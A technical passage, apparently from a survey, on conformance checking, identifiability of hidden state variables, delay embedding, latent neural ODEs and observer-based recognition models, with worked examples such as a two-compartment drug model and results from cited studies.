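In 304 new ten-step tests, the car's reachable sets contained 98.9% of the readings. The other 1.1%, about 33 readings, could come from as many as 33 different tests. When the method also had to estimate the car's dimensions and steering ratio, coverage fell to 93.6%. Enlarging the uncertainty sets by 20% raised the two figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, and tripling them covered every reading. Lützow and Althoff say such a large factor was needed because of outliers in the data.

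The third experiment used recordings from a six-joint KUKA industrial robot. Lützow and colleagues fitted trace-conformant models to 200 tests, each with five 0.1-second steps. The models reproduced about 98% of new tests. The team had smoothed the recorded angles, velocities and torques, so the result applies to the smoothed signals. To keep the number of unknowns small, they gave each joint its own sensor-error limit but used a single scaling factor for all twelve disturbances. This choice of generators restricted in advance how the program could split deviations between W and V.

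### What conformance transfers to the real system

If a conformant model cannot reach an output, the real system cannot reach it either. Lützow and Althoff rely on this property to justify using such models in safety proofs. It holds when the model covers everything the real system can do, but experiments only show that the model covers the recorded tests.

The property is also stated for outputs, which here are sensor readings. Lützow and colleagues point out that with noisy measurements, all guarantees refer to "the measured quantities rather than to the true states". Adding a calibrated limit on the sensor error, as with Wang and Angeli's tubes, gives a set for the physical quantity being measured. This doesn't rely on the fitted V, but it holds only for runs no longer than the tests. Over longer runs, the set of readings itself depends on the split between W and V. Variables that no sensor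 reads need further assumptions, which are covered in "A two-variable system with one variable unmeasured".

Simulation conformance is stricter still. It requires the model to reproduce every recorded change of state, and it can transfer properties of the model's states to the real system. But it needs state measurements, and noise in those measurements can be mistaken for changes of state. In the scalar example with W = 0 and V = 0.5, the true state never moves, but two successive readings can differ by as much as 1. Treating readings as states therefore requires a disturbance limit of 1, and the model's reachable set then extends 100 in each direction after 100 steps.

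One application shows how a finite number of tests can miss part of a disturbance. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) use conformant identification to decide whether a control problem warrants reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. They attribute all deviations to W, which is reasonable because their simulations measure every state variable. They then draw disturbances from W and compare a standard model-based controller with one that knows the disturbances in advance. If knowing the disturbances hardly helps, or if the deviations show no pattern that a controller could learn, they advise against reinforcement learning.

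The advice was right in all five test problems. In the four where the advice was not to train a controller, no trained controller beat the model-based one, and the screening was 7 to 21 times faster than training. Identification was the slowest part and took more than two hours for a system with ten outputs.

One of the problems involved a small quadrotor hovering 2 to 7 centimetres above the ground, where the air pushed down by its rotors adds lift that the model omits. The method estimated from 30 simulated flights that this effect changes the vertical velocity by 0.003 to 0.036 metres per second in each step. The formula behind the simulation gives 0.042 metres per second at a height of 2 centimetres. The flights probably never came quite that low, so the fitted set excludes a disturbance that can occur in the intended operating range.

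Lützow and colleagues derive a bound on how often such gaps matter. If a linear program fits d scaling factors to N independent tests, the model covers a new test from the same distribution with an average probability of at least

1 − d/(N + 1).

With two scaling factors, as in the scalar example, and 200 tests, the bound is 99%. A stronger version bounds the coverage of the particular model obtained. For a pendulum with five scaling factors and 500 tests, the model covers at least 95% of new tests, with confidence above 99.9999%. The bound does not apply to runs longer than the tests, to changed operating conditions, or to the overlapping tests from the Schunk arm, which are not independent.

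Lützow and Althoff require the verification algorithm to be the same as the one used for identification or more conservative. Suppose the deviation is 0.5 and the identification software makes every output set 0.1 too wide on each side. It will then accept limits on disturbance and sensor error that add up to only 0.4. If a more precise program uses these limits in the safety proof, its reachable set will not contain the recorded reading.

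Linearization causes a similar problem, because a set that covers the tests in the linearized model may be too small for the nonlinear one. In quadrotor simulations, Lützow and colleagues ran a search using the nonlinear model and the fitted sets, and it failed to reproduce about 5% of the tests used for fitting. After they added a bound on the linearization error to the model's uncertainty, the model reproduced all of these tests. For simulation conformance, the correction made the output sets 7% to 30% larger.

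Conformance does not guarantee that a controller that stabilizes the model will also stabilize the real system. Liu and colleagues used their conformant models of the Schunk arm to design feedback controllers. For most joints, the models without communication delay led to feedback so strong that the real arm became unstable. The models had covered all the earlier tests, but none of those tests had used such strong feedback. Once the team added data from the unstable runs, the disturbance sets became so large that no controller met the requirements. When the model included both the observer and the delay, the first design worked on all six joints, and all readings in the validation run stayed within the predicted sets.

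## A two-variable system with one variable unmeasured

In most of the examples so far, sensors read every state variable, if only with noise. Suppose now that a system has two state variables and a sensor for just one of them:

X₁′ = −aX₁ + bX₂

X₂′ = cX₁ − dX₂,

where the prime denotes a rate of change. X₁ could be the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood and X₂ its concentration in an organ. Blood tests give X₁, nobody measures X₂, and a, b, c and d are unknown. The drug damages the organ if X₂ reaches 5.

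To see what the blood tests can reveal, eliminate X₂. The first equation gives bX₂ = X₁′ + aX₁. Differentiating the first equation and then substituting this and the second equation gives

X₁″ + (a + d)X₁′ + (ad − bc)X₁ = 0.

*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) uses this system to introduce the input-output equation, which contains only measured variables, their derivatives and the model's unknowns. Even unlimited, noise-free readings of X₁ determine only this equation's two coefficients, a + d and ad − bc, and two coefficients are not enough to work out the four parameters a, b, c and d.

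The parameter values (a, b, c, d) = (1, 1, 1, 2) and (1.5, 0.125, 10, 1.5) both give a + d = 3 and ad − bc = 1, so any record of X₁ that one model produces, the other also produces from a suitable starting value of X₂. If the blood concentration peaks at 1, then X₁′ = 0 at the peak and the organ concentration there is a/b, which is 1 in the first model and 12 in the second. Both models are physically possible (the second could describe an organ with an eighth of the blood's volume). We can therefore tell from the data whether X₁ stays below 5, but not whether X₂ does.

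### Observability presupposes a model

If the engineer knows a and b, the record of X₁ gives the hidden concentration directly:

X₂ = (X₁′ + aX₁)/b.

The system is therefore observable whenever b is not zero. In general, a linear system x′ = Ax with n state variables and readings y = Cx is observable if the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked on top of each other, have rank n. Here the stack has rows (1, 0) and (−a, b), so its rank is 2 unless b = 0. If b = 0, the organ has no effect on the blood, so blood tests give no information about X₂. A proof may still work if X₂ fades by itself, a property called detectability, which "A latent certificate that misses an unsafe physical state" covers.

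The drug system is observable, which means that the organ concentration can be recovered from blood tests if the model is known. But it is not structurally identifiable, because even unlimited noise-free data would not determine all of the model's parameters. A state estimator with the wrong parameters could put the organ concentration at 12 instead of 1 and still predict every blood test perfectly.

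A few temporary measurements of X₂ would resolve this. Each one gives an equation linear in 1/b and a/b, so two measurements determine a and b if the ratio of X₁′ to X₁ differs between them. The coefficients of the input-output equation then give c and d.

### Changing the hidden coordinates

The hidden variable of the second model is 4X₁ + 8X₂ in terms of the first. This is one case of a general construction. Let y be the readings and s the hidden variables, with y′ = F(y, s) and s′ = G(y, s). Choose new hidden coordinates s̃ = T(y, s), where T is smooth and has a smooth inverse in s for every y. The new model is

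y′ = F(y, s)

s̃′ = (∂T/∂y)F(y, s) + (∂T/∂s)G(y, s),

with s = T⁻¹(y, s̃) on the right-hand side. It produces exactly the same readings. With T = 4X₁ + 8X₂, the second line becomes 4(−X₁ + X₂) + 8(X₁ − 2X₂) = 10X₁ − 1.5s̃, as in the second model.

This affects the model error f − g. Suppose the first model is true and the second is learned. At X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1, the true rates are 0 and −1. Entering the same two numbers into the learned model gives −1.375 and 8.5, so the model seems badly wrong. If the engineer first translates the state into the learned coordinates, (1, 12), the learned rates are 0 and −8. These translate back to 0 and −1, so the error is zero. An error bound for the full state therefore depends on T, and the readings contain no information about T.

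Several recent papers narrow the choice of coordinates. *Learning Individual Dynamics from Sparse Cross-Sectional Snapshots* (2026) proves that a latent neural ODE without further structure cannot rule out any smooth invertible change of coordinates. Its method maps the data to latent states with a standard normal distribution, which leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses recordings of a stochastic system under several noise levels. If the noise changes by a different ratio in each latent coordinate, the data determine the coordinates up to their order, scale and zero point. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) obtains the same kind of result from experiments that intervene on the latent variables. Because the scale and zero point remain unknown, a limit of 5 still has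 no meaning. The last two results also assume that a noise-free reading determines the whole latent state, but a blood test does not.

### When known physics fixes the hidden variable

Loman and colleagues prove that a neural ODE is structurally identifiable exactly when every state variable is measured. With full measurements, the data give each variable's rate of change, which equals the right-hand side at the states the system visits. If X₂ is hidden, adding any constant k to its trajectory and replacing each right-hand side f(X₁, X₂) with f(X₁, X₂ − k) leaves the measurements unchanged, so they do not determine the functions uniquely.

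Knowing the form of the equations can rule out some such alternatives. In the drug system, a shift by k would add the constants −bk and dk to the two equations. The equations have no constant terms, which rules out shifts but not 4X₁ + 8X₂.

Loman and colleagues work through examples in which part of the physics is known. In one, two substances activate each other and decay at the same unknown rate d:

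X₁′ = f(X₂) − dX₁

X₂′ = X₁ − dX₂.

If we measure only X₂, the input-output equation is X₂″ = −2dX₂′ − d²X₂ + f(X₂). The coefficient of X₂′ gives d, and the remaining terms then give f. We can recover the hidden X₁ from the second equation, where its coefficient of exactly 1 fixes the scale of X₁.

Now let X₁ decay at a different rate, c. The data then determine only c + d and the combination f(X₂) − cdX₂. For c = 0.8 and d = 0.3, swapping the two rates changes neither of these, nor f. Yet when X₂ is steady at 2, the hidden X₁ is 0.6 before the swap and 1.6 after. Loman and colleagues fitted this model to simulated data from eight starting states. Their 25 best fits to X₂ had widely different functions f, roughly the true one plus a linear term, and predicted X₁ incorrectly.

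Measuring X₁ instead of X₂ solves the problem, provided that d is not zero and that f is not a straight line and has no flat stretches. When X₁ was measured in the simulations, only functions close to the true f fitted the data. Knowing the starting values of both variables also solves it, because the second equation gives d = (X₁(0) − X₂′(0))/X₂(0).

Another example is a reaction network with X₁′ = f(X₂) − dX₁ and X₂′ = X₁ − f(X₂). Adding the equations gives X₂′ = (1 − d)X₁ − X₁′. If X₁ is measured, then for a suitable f the data determine d and therefore every change in X₂, but finding its level requires one known value of X₂. Without that value, an engineer could prove that X₂ rises by no more than 5 but not that it stays below 5.

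The Lotka–Volterra model of a predator and its prey has two unknown interaction terms, which vanish when either species is absent. Counting both species determines both terms. If only the prey are counted, multiplying the number of predators by a constant and raising it to a power can leave the prey record unchanged. Loman and colleagues describe the hidden population as determined up to such changes, but other changes also leave the record unchanged. For example, the predator scale can be distorted slightly in a region where both species are present, and the two interaction terms adjusted to match, without breaking any of the stated conditions. Even if the interaction terms are proportional to each other, a scale factor remains unknown.

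Some ambiguities don't matter for safety. In X′ = f(X) − dX, with X measured and both f and d unknown, a change in f can cancel an increase in d, so neither is identifiable. But a reachability calculation uses only the right-hand side as a whole, and the data determine that.

### One reading with two successors

Modeling X₁ alone, as X₁′ = g(X₁), avoids hidden coordinates but leaves an error that more data cannot reduce. In the first drug model, X₁′ = X₂ − 1 whenever X₁ = 1. If X₂ can be anywhere between 0 and 3, the same blood test result can precede a rise at rate 2 or a fall at rate 1, and no function g gives both. Choosing g(1) = 0.5 minimizes the largest possible error, which is still 1.5. The model error at a given reading depends on the hidden concentration.

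Ouala, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Partially-Observed Chaotic Systems* with a point that spirals in the plane while a sensor reads only its horizontal coordinate. The point passes through the same horizontal position in different directions, so no smooth differential equation in that coordinate alone can reproduce the readings. A single-variable equation also cannot describe a concentration that rises and then falls, because its solutions never reverse direction. *Characteristic Sensitivity Ensembles for Inference of Hidden Dynamics from Marginal Observations* (2026) reports the same limitation for distributions of readings. When a hidden, decaying variable influenced the measured one, a one-variable neural ODE fitted the distributions less well than one with an additional latent variable.

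Treating the hidden variable as a disturbance gives a valid but loose bound. The equation X₁′ = −X₁ + 1.5 + w, with |w| ≤ 1.5, covers every organ concentration X₂ between 0 and 3. This model lets w stay at 1.5 forever, so X₁ can approach 3. In the real system the organ concentration also falls, and X₁ never exceeds 1.42 after starting from 1. The engineer also has to know the range of X₂, or the range of X₁′ at each reading, and a finite record may not include the extremes.

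Adding latent variables improves predictions but does not recover the hidden variable. Ouala and colleagues fitted such models to 10,000 readings of the first of the three Lorenz variables. The root mean square error one step ahead was 0.0008 with three coordinates in total and 0.000007 with six. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate, was 0.87 in the six-coordinate model, while the true value is 0.91. The learned trajectories had a similar shape to the true ones but in different coordinates. *A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025) reports the same when only the third Lorenz variable is hidden: the learned equations reproduced the two measured variables, but the data could not determine the values of the third.

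### Delay embedding

Past readings can take the place of the hidden variable. With time in hours, both drug models satisfy

X₁(t + 1) = 0.755X₁(t) − 0.050X₁(t − 1).

Two readings an hour apart therefore determine all later ones. They are the coordinates of a delay embedding, which describes the state by a list of readings from different times. Each list has only one successor, so the error of a model in these coordinates is well defined. But if the readings are noisy, every coordinate contains measurement error, so least squares gives biased coefficients, as in the scalar system.

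Floris Takens and Dirk Aeyels proved around 1980 that this works for most nonlinear systems. Ammar and Vivalda summarize both results in *On the Genericity of the Observability of Controlled Discrete-Time Systems* (2005). Suppose the states form a compact manifold of dimension n, the dynamics are smooth and invertible, and a sensor returns one noise-free number. Then 2n + 1 readings distinguish all states for generic systems and sensors. "Generic" means that exceptions may exist, but an arbitrarily small change to the system or the sensor removes them.

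The number 2n + 1 comes from counting equations. For two different states to give the same 2n + 1 readings, their combined 2n coordinates would have to satisfy 2n + 1 equations. That is one more equation than there are unknowns, so two states normally cannot match in this way. Fewer readings may be enough, as in the drug system, where n = 2 and two readings suffice. Ammar and Vivalda extend the result to systems with inputs, provided there are more outputs than inputs.

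Takens also proved that the map from states to lists of readings is generically an embedding, so it has a smooth inverse on the set of lists that can occur. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (2021) adds that the delay must not match the periods of too many periodic motions. For example, a sensor that reads an oscillation once per period always returns the same number. *Neural delay differential equations* (2024) uses the inverse to show that the measured variable obeys a delay differential equation, meaning that the variable's rate of change depends on its present and past values. A neural network can learn this equation from the readings alone.

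The theorem recovers the dynamics only up to a smooth change of coordinates, as *An Information Criterion for Inferring Coupling in Distributed Dynamical Systems* (2016) points out. Some properties survive this change. The recovered system settles down, oscillates or behaves chaotically whenever the true one does, and *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System* (2016) notes that measurements at one point can sometimes reconstruct the attractor of a turbulent fluid. But a limit on the organ concentration is not such a property. In the first drug model

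X₂(t) = 0.886X₁(t) − 0.183X₁(t − 1),

while in the second the same two readings give 11.08X₁(t) − 1.46X₁(t − 1).

The theorem also does not bound how much the inverse amplifies noise. If each reading is accurate to within n, the formula for the first model gives X₂ to within 1.07n. With readings only 0.01 hours apart, the corresponding formula could give an error as large as 198n, because it estimates a slope from two almost equal numbers. The longer delay works well here because the equations are known and there is no process noise, which would add error by disturbing the system between readings.

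### Networks in observable normal form

An ordinary latent neural ODE may contain latent variables that its output does not reveal. Wendland, Freitag and Kschischo (2026), in *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time*, avoid this by restricting the network to an observable normal form. With two latent variables and one reading it is

Z₁′ = Z₂ + φ₁(Z₁, u)

Z₂′ = φ₂(Z₁, Z₂, u)

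with the reading y = Z₁, where u is the input and φ₁ and φ₂ are neural networks. The first equation gives Z₂ = y′ − φ₁(y, u), so the history of readings and inputs always determines the latent state. Longer versions add one equation at a time in the same way. Wendland and colleagues call a system uniformly observable if different starting states give different outputs under every possible input.

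The normal form does not make the latent state unique. For the drug system, one can set φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = −Z₁ − 3Z₂, or φ₁ = −3Z₁ and φ₂ = −Z₁. Both versions predict the same blood tests, but when X₁ peaks at 1, Z₂ is 0 in the first and 3 in the second, and neither value is the organ concentration. The form suits tasks that depend only on the measured variables.

Wendland and colleagues predict how patients' measurements would change under different treatments. They prove that these predictions are identifiable if the latent state is observable, even when a hidden factor influences both the treatment and the measurement at the same moment. The simple form of their result requires such factors to be independent over time. The data must also include comparable patients who received the treatments in question.

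In simulated cancer data, adding the normal form to the network reduced the average error in the estimated treatment effects from 0.529 to 0.172 for tumour volume and from 2.029 to 0.093 for body weight. The true effects on tumour volume were between −0.011 and 0.011, so the remaining error was more than 15 times as large as any of them. But this error was nearly the same for all five treatments, so the estimated differences between treatments were almost correct. For example, the effects of the first two treatments differed by 0.0137 in the model and by 0.0136 in the simulation. The ordinary neural ODE gave the same estimate for all five.

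The normal form also improved short-term forecasts. The error for tumour volume one treatment cycle ahead was 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary network. After six cycles the two errors were almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.22. Wendland and colleagues also trained the network on hospital records of patients with sepsis and tested it on records from another country. Such data can confirm forecasts only under the treatment the patient received.

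### Known equations for the measured variables

The formula X₂ = (X₁′ + aX₁)/b uses only the first equation of the drug system. To apply it, an engineer needs to know how the hidden variable acts on the measured one in physical units, including the values of a and b. The engineer can then compute X₂ from the readings and learn the law for X₂′ from data, even with a neural network.

*Learning Physics Informed Neural ODEs With Partial Measurements* (Ghanem, Demirkaya and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method for this situation. A neural network replaces the unknown equation of an unmeasured variable, and the known equations stay as they are. At each time step, the method predicts the state, corrects it using the new reading (much as a Kalman filter does) and then adjusts the network's weights to fit the corrected state. Correcting the state first gives the network an estimate of the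 unmeasured variable to learn from.

One test used the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell, with measurements of the membrane voltage and two of the three gating variables, which control the flow of ions. The third gating variable was hidden and its equation unknown, but it appears in the known voltage equation. The table shows the root mean square error as a share of the variable's range, alongside the best result from five other methods.

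| System | Ghanem and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic oscillator | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Cart with a pendulum | 0.9% | 28% |
| Yeast glycolysis | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Electromechanical positioning system (real data) | 9.5% | 62% |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | 15% | 24% |

These are average errors along trajectories, not worst-case bounds. Ghanem and colleagues define a state as identifiable if different states give different readings at a single moment, and they acknowledge that this is not feasible with fewer sensors than state variables. They rely on the known physics to make up for the missing measurements but offer no test of whether it does. For small models, the input-output equation can provide one.

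How much an engineer can prove about a single hidden variable depends on what remains undetermined:

| Undetermined | Example | A claim the data can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth invertible change | Neural ODE, delay embedding | X₁ stays below 2 |
| A positive scale factor | Drug system with known d and b > 0 | X₂ never doubles |
| The zero point | Reaction network with X₁ measured | X₂ rises by at most 5 |
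| Nothing | Drug system with known a and b | X₂ stays below 5 |

### Unlimited data and real data

All these claims assume perfect readings. Practical identifiability asks whether finite, noisy data determine the unknowns accurately enough. Suppose a laboratory takes a blood test every two hours. The drug system then satisfies

X₁(t + 2) = 0.471X₁(t) − 0.0025X₁(t − 2).

The last coefficient equals exp(−2(a + d)), so exact data would give a + d = 3. If noise leaves an uncertainty of 0.01 in this coefficient, any value of a + d above 2.2 is possible. More frequent tests just after a dose would narrow this range, because part of the response fades within an hour, but no schedule of blood tests, however accurate, would separate a from d.

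Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, use practical identifiability to choose the size of a network. Their workflow, iNODE, considers only networks with at least four observations per parameter. It writes each network into the differential equation as an explicit formula and fits all the parameters together. It then derives confidence intervals from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as each parameter changes. A combined score ranks the networks by prediction error, number of parameters and width of the intervals. A final step can remove weights that are both small and uncertain.

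One test involved an epidemic in which people are susceptible, infectious or recovered. Only the number of infectious people was measured, and a network with eight parameters had to learn how the transmission rate changed over time. The choice of experiments mattered more than the number of measurements:

| Data | Widest confidence interval |
|---|---|
| One outbreak, 60 measurements | 1,757% |
| One outbreak, 80 measurements | 474% |
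| Two outbreaks with different starting numbers, 40 measurements each | 17% |

iNODE recovered the transmission rate from the data of two outbreaks with an error of 0.16%. A conventionally trained network with 34 parameters fitted the epidemic curves to within 1.1%, but its transmission rate was off by 20%. Checking the fit to the measured variable would not have revealed this error. The result does not isolate the effect of the selection step, because the two workflows also used different fitting methods. The conventional search included a network of the size iNODE chose, yet it did not recover the transmission rate comparably well.

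With every state variable measured, iNODE also did better than Goyal and Benner's architecture on the cubic oscillator from their study. An iNODE network with 32 parameters had an error of about 4% from a new starting state, compared with 12% to 14% for their architecture with 1,362 parameters. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto could not compute confidence intervals for the larger network because its Fisher matrix was singular. Individual weights may be undetermined even when the function is not, since two identical neurons can share their output weight in any proportion without changing the function. The singular matrix therefore does not by itself mean that the vector field is uncertain.

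The opposite mistake is more dangerous when a variable is hidden. If an engineer fixes a = 1 and b = 1 in the drug system to remove redundant parameters, good data will give narrow confidence intervals around c = 1 and d = 2. The model will put the organ concentration at 1 when the blood concentration peaks, even if the true value is 12. The intervals are narrow only because the engineer chose the hidden variable's coordinates, so they can't support a limit on X₂ unless a and b come from physics or measurements of the organ.

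## Latent ODEs fitted to sparse and irregular records

Delay embedding describes a state by readings taken at fixed intervals, but many records have no fixed interval. The PhysioNet 2012 dataset, for example, covers the first 48 hours of 8,000 intensive-care stays. Staff took measurements at irregular times and recorded only some of 37 quantities each time. For such data, a latent ODE fits one neural ODE to all the records and summarizes each record as a starting latent state, from which it can predict readings at any time.

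### From a record to a prediction

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, introduced the design. It has three parts:

1. A recognition network processes the record from the last reading to the first. It returns a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of z₀, the latent state at the start of the record. These define a Gaussian distribution.
2. A neural ODE, dz/dt = g(z), moves a value drawn from this distribution forward in time. The network g is the same for every record.
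3. A decoder turns the latent state at each time into a predicted reading.

Chen and colleagues used a recurrent recognition network, which updates its internal state with each reading. In *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series*, Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud (2019) added a second neural ODE that changes this state between readings, so that a gap of an hour affects it differently from a gap of a minute.

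Training adjusts all the parts together to maximize

E[log p(y₀, …, y_N | z₀)] − KL(q(z₀) ‖ p(z₀)),

where q is the distribution from the recognition network and p(z₀) is a fixed standard normal distribution, the prior. The first term rewards starting states whose decoded trajectories make the recorded readings likely. If the assumed sensor noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this term equals a constant minus the average sum of squared residuals divided by 2σ². The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes distributions that differ from the prior. For one coordinate with mean m and standard deviation s, it is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). Narrowing s from 1 to 0.1 around a mean of zero costs 1.8, so it pays only if the first term rises by more than that.

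In one of the original experiments, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 noisy two-dimensional spirals, half clockwise and half anticlockwise. They fitted a latent ODE with four latent coordinates to 30, 50 or 100 readings per spiral and predicted 100 later points. The root mean square errors were 0.164, 0.150 and 0.135, compared with 0.394, 0.320 and 0.181 for a recurrent network, so the latent ODE's advantage was largest for the sparsest records.

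### Four errors in one prediction

A predicted reading can be wrong because of the starting latent state, the latent dynamics or the decoder, and the reading used to check it contains sensor error. To separate these, choose an ideal encoder that assigns a latent state z* to each true state x. (The choice matters because the readings do not fix the latent coordinates.) Let ĥ be the decoder, h the true sensor map and v the sensor error. The residual is then

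y − ĥ(z) = v + [h(x) − ĥ(z*)] + [ĥ(z*) − ĥ(z)].

The first bracket is the decoder error. The second comes from the difference between z and z*, which the growth bound from the first section limits. Here d bounds the error in the starting latent state, and e bounds the gap between g(z*) and the rate of change of z*. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor K, its gain, the second bracket is at most

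K[d·exp(Lt) + (e/L)(exp(Lt) − 1)].

With L = 1, a starting error of 0.01 can grow to 1.48 after 5 time units, and a decoder with gain 2 raises that to 2.97. The table adds illustrative values for the other errors.

| Error | Size | Largest effect on the residual at the start | After 5 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting latent state | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.97 |
| Latent dynamics | 0.01 per time unit | 0 | 2.95 |
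| Decoder | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sensor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These are worst cases. The starting error does grow to 1.48 if dz/dt = z, but it shrinks to 0.00007 if dz/dt = −z, which has the same Lipschitz constant.

A small residual does not imply small errors, because the errors can cancel. Suppose the ideal latent state is 1 and a perfect sensor would return 2. The real sensor returns 2.02, the recognition network estimates the latent state as 1.03, and the decoder returns 2z − 0.04 instead of 2z. The predicted reading is then 2.02 and the residual is zero, but the latent error of 0.03 could still shift a reading by 8.9 after 5 time units. A residual at the starting time also does not test the latent dynamics.

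Small residuals over a whole record exclude many but not all such combinations. In a system that forgets its starting state, late residuals contain almost no information about the starting error. With dz/dt = −z, an error of 0.5 falls to 0.003 after 5 time units. An error in a latent coordinate that the decoder does not use also has no effect on the residuals until it spreads to other coordinates. A sparse record also has no residuals between readings. Rubanova and colleagues simulated a one-legged hopper falling to the ground and found that the latent state changed fastest at the moment of impact. They could check predictions at every time step because they had the full simulation, but in a field record the impact might fall between readings.

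The same experiment suggests how much the starting state matters. Rubanova and colleagues replaced the recurrent recognition network with their own, which reduced the mean squared error of the reconstructed trajectories from 0.0277 to 0.0030 when the models received 30% of the time points, and from 0.0045 to 0.0029 when they received 50%. Since training adjusts all the parts together, some of the improvement may come from better latent dynamics or a better decoder.

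### Why the starting distribution is not an enclosure

A reachability proof requires a set that is certain to contain the starting state z₀*. The recognition network returns a Gaussian distribution, whose density is positive everywhere, so no bounded set contains all of it. Truncating it at two or three standard deviations gives a bounded set, but whether that set contains z₀* depends on the assumptions behind the distribution.

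Suppose a latent quantity stays constant, the decoder returns it unchanged and the assumed sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 readings, the exact distribution under these assumptions has a standard deviation of 1/√401 ≈ 0.05. If the sensor always reads 0.3 too high, the distribution is centred about six standard deviations from the true value, and more readings narrow it without correcting its centre. On the hopper data, the average entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its spread, fell steadily as Rubanova and colleagues supplied more readings. This fall would be expected of a working recognition network, but it does not measure how often the true value lies within the distribution's range.

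The distribution over the latent state can also be too narrow if it has only a separate standard deviation for each coordinate, because it then cannot represent correlations. If two latent coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 given the readings, training pushes their standard deviations towards 0.44 times the correct values.

Process noise is another problem, because a latent ODE computes the entire trajectory from z₀ and cannot represent later disturbances. A latent stochastic differential equation (latent SDE) adds random disturbances to the latent motion. *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) compares the two on simulated drug-response data. As process noise increased to moderate and high levels, the latent ODE's predictions became markedly worse, especially on scores that assess the whole predicted distribution, while the latent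 SDE's scores stayed more stable.

*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* tests the calibration of latent SDEs by dividing squared residuals by the variance the model predicts for them, so a well-calibrated model averages 1. A model that used the actual time between readings stayed close to 1, even for gaps shorter and longer than any in training. A second version assumed every gap was 0.005. Process noise adds variance roughly in proportion to elapsed time, so this version overstates the variance when the gap is 0.001 and understates it when the gap is 0.010. Both versions recovered the latent coordinates almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.997, so accurate coordinates are not evidence that a model's error estimates are accurate.

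*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) examines models of a nerve cell trained on current and voltage, and concludes that recovering the hidden states does not show that a model has the right mechanism. Adding current branches to the model made the hidden coordinates vary less from fit to fit, but did not establish that the dynamics were correct.

An engineer could get a guaranteed enclosure by discarding every z₀ whose prediction differs from any reading by more than n + c + K(e/L)(exp(Lt) − 1), where n bounds the sensor error and c the decoder error. The remaining set contains the ideal starting state z₀*, because its predictions stay within this limit. With the values in the table, the limit is 0.15 at the start and 3.10 after 5 time units, so late readings exclude little unless e is very small. The method also needs values for c and e, which the training objective does not provide. Even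 with an exact model, the set may be large unless the latent state is observable, as it is in the normal form of Wendland and colleagues.

### Recognition models from observer theory

Control engineers have long estimated unmeasured states with observers, auxiliary systems that take the readings as input. Buisson-Fenet, Morgenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Recognition Models to Learn Dynamics from Partial Observations with Neural ODEs*, use one to find the starting state. Their design is based on the Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger (KKL) observer, which feeds the readings into a stable linear system,

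dξ/dt = Λξ + By.

Because the system is stable, its internal state ξ depends less and less on its starting value and eventually depends only on the readings. A nonlinear map then converts ξ into an estimate of x.

For the system dx/dt = −x with reading y = x, one can estimate x by running dξ/dt = −kξ + y with k greater than 1. Without noise, ξ approaches x/(k − 1), so the estimate is (k − 1)ξ, and its error shrinks as exp(−kt). Sensor errors of up to n can shift the estimate by up to n(k − 1)/k. Raising k from 2 to 20 makes the estimate converge ten times as fast but increases this maximum shift from 0.5n to 0.95n.

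Buisson-Fenet and colleagues run the observer backwards from time t_c to time 0, starting from an arbitrary observer state ξ. A neural network converts the value of ξ at time 0 into the system's starting state, and a neural ODE predicts the trajectory from there. For a system with inputs, the network also needs the inputs over the same period.

The design has a convergence guarantee for systems without inputs. If the state stays in a bounded region and past readings distinguish all states, then for almost any sufficiently fast Λ there is a map from ξ to an estimate of x whose error tends to zero over time. With one sensor and two state variables, ξ needs three coordinates. There is no comparable rule for choosing the size of a recurrent recognition network.

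The theorem proves that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. It also assumes noiseless readings at every moment, while a real record has to be interpolated. In a sparse record, the interpolation error acts as additional sensor noise. Because t_c is finite, the observer's state also still depends partly on its arbitrary starting value.

Buisson-Fenet and colleagues first tested the method on simulations of a building in an earthquake, a nerve cell and the Van der Pol oscillator, each with a single noisy sensor. They trained ten models per method on 50 three-second runs and used them to predict 100 new runs. The observer-based models generally predicted better than models that received the raw readings or used a recurrent network. For the building, which has four state variables, all methods needed about 0.9 seconds of readings before the error levelled off,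 though the observer-based model continued to improve with longer records. An observer tuned for one noise level performed worse at others.

They also used recordings from a Wandercraft robotic exoskeleton. The team fixed its base to a wall, drove a hip motor at various frequencies and measured two of four state variables. They trained on 265 runs of 0.2 seconds and tested on 2-second runs at frequencies not used in training. The root mean square error was 110 for an existing linear model and 0.72 for the neural ODE with an observer. Requiring two of the variables to be the rates of change of the other two lowered the neural ODE's error slightly, to 0.66, and gave the latent state a physical meaning.

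On this dataset, the observer offered no clear advantage over simpler recognition models. With one model trained per method, the errors on long runs were 0.60 with the observer, 0.58 with raw readings and 0.56 with a recurrent network. Correcting the state with new readings helped much more. When a Kalman filter combined the learned model with readings from both sensors, the error of the observer-based version fell to 0.12, though the filter was then estimating the same quantities it received. With the hip angle alone, the error was 0.37.

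### Learned observers and sensor noise

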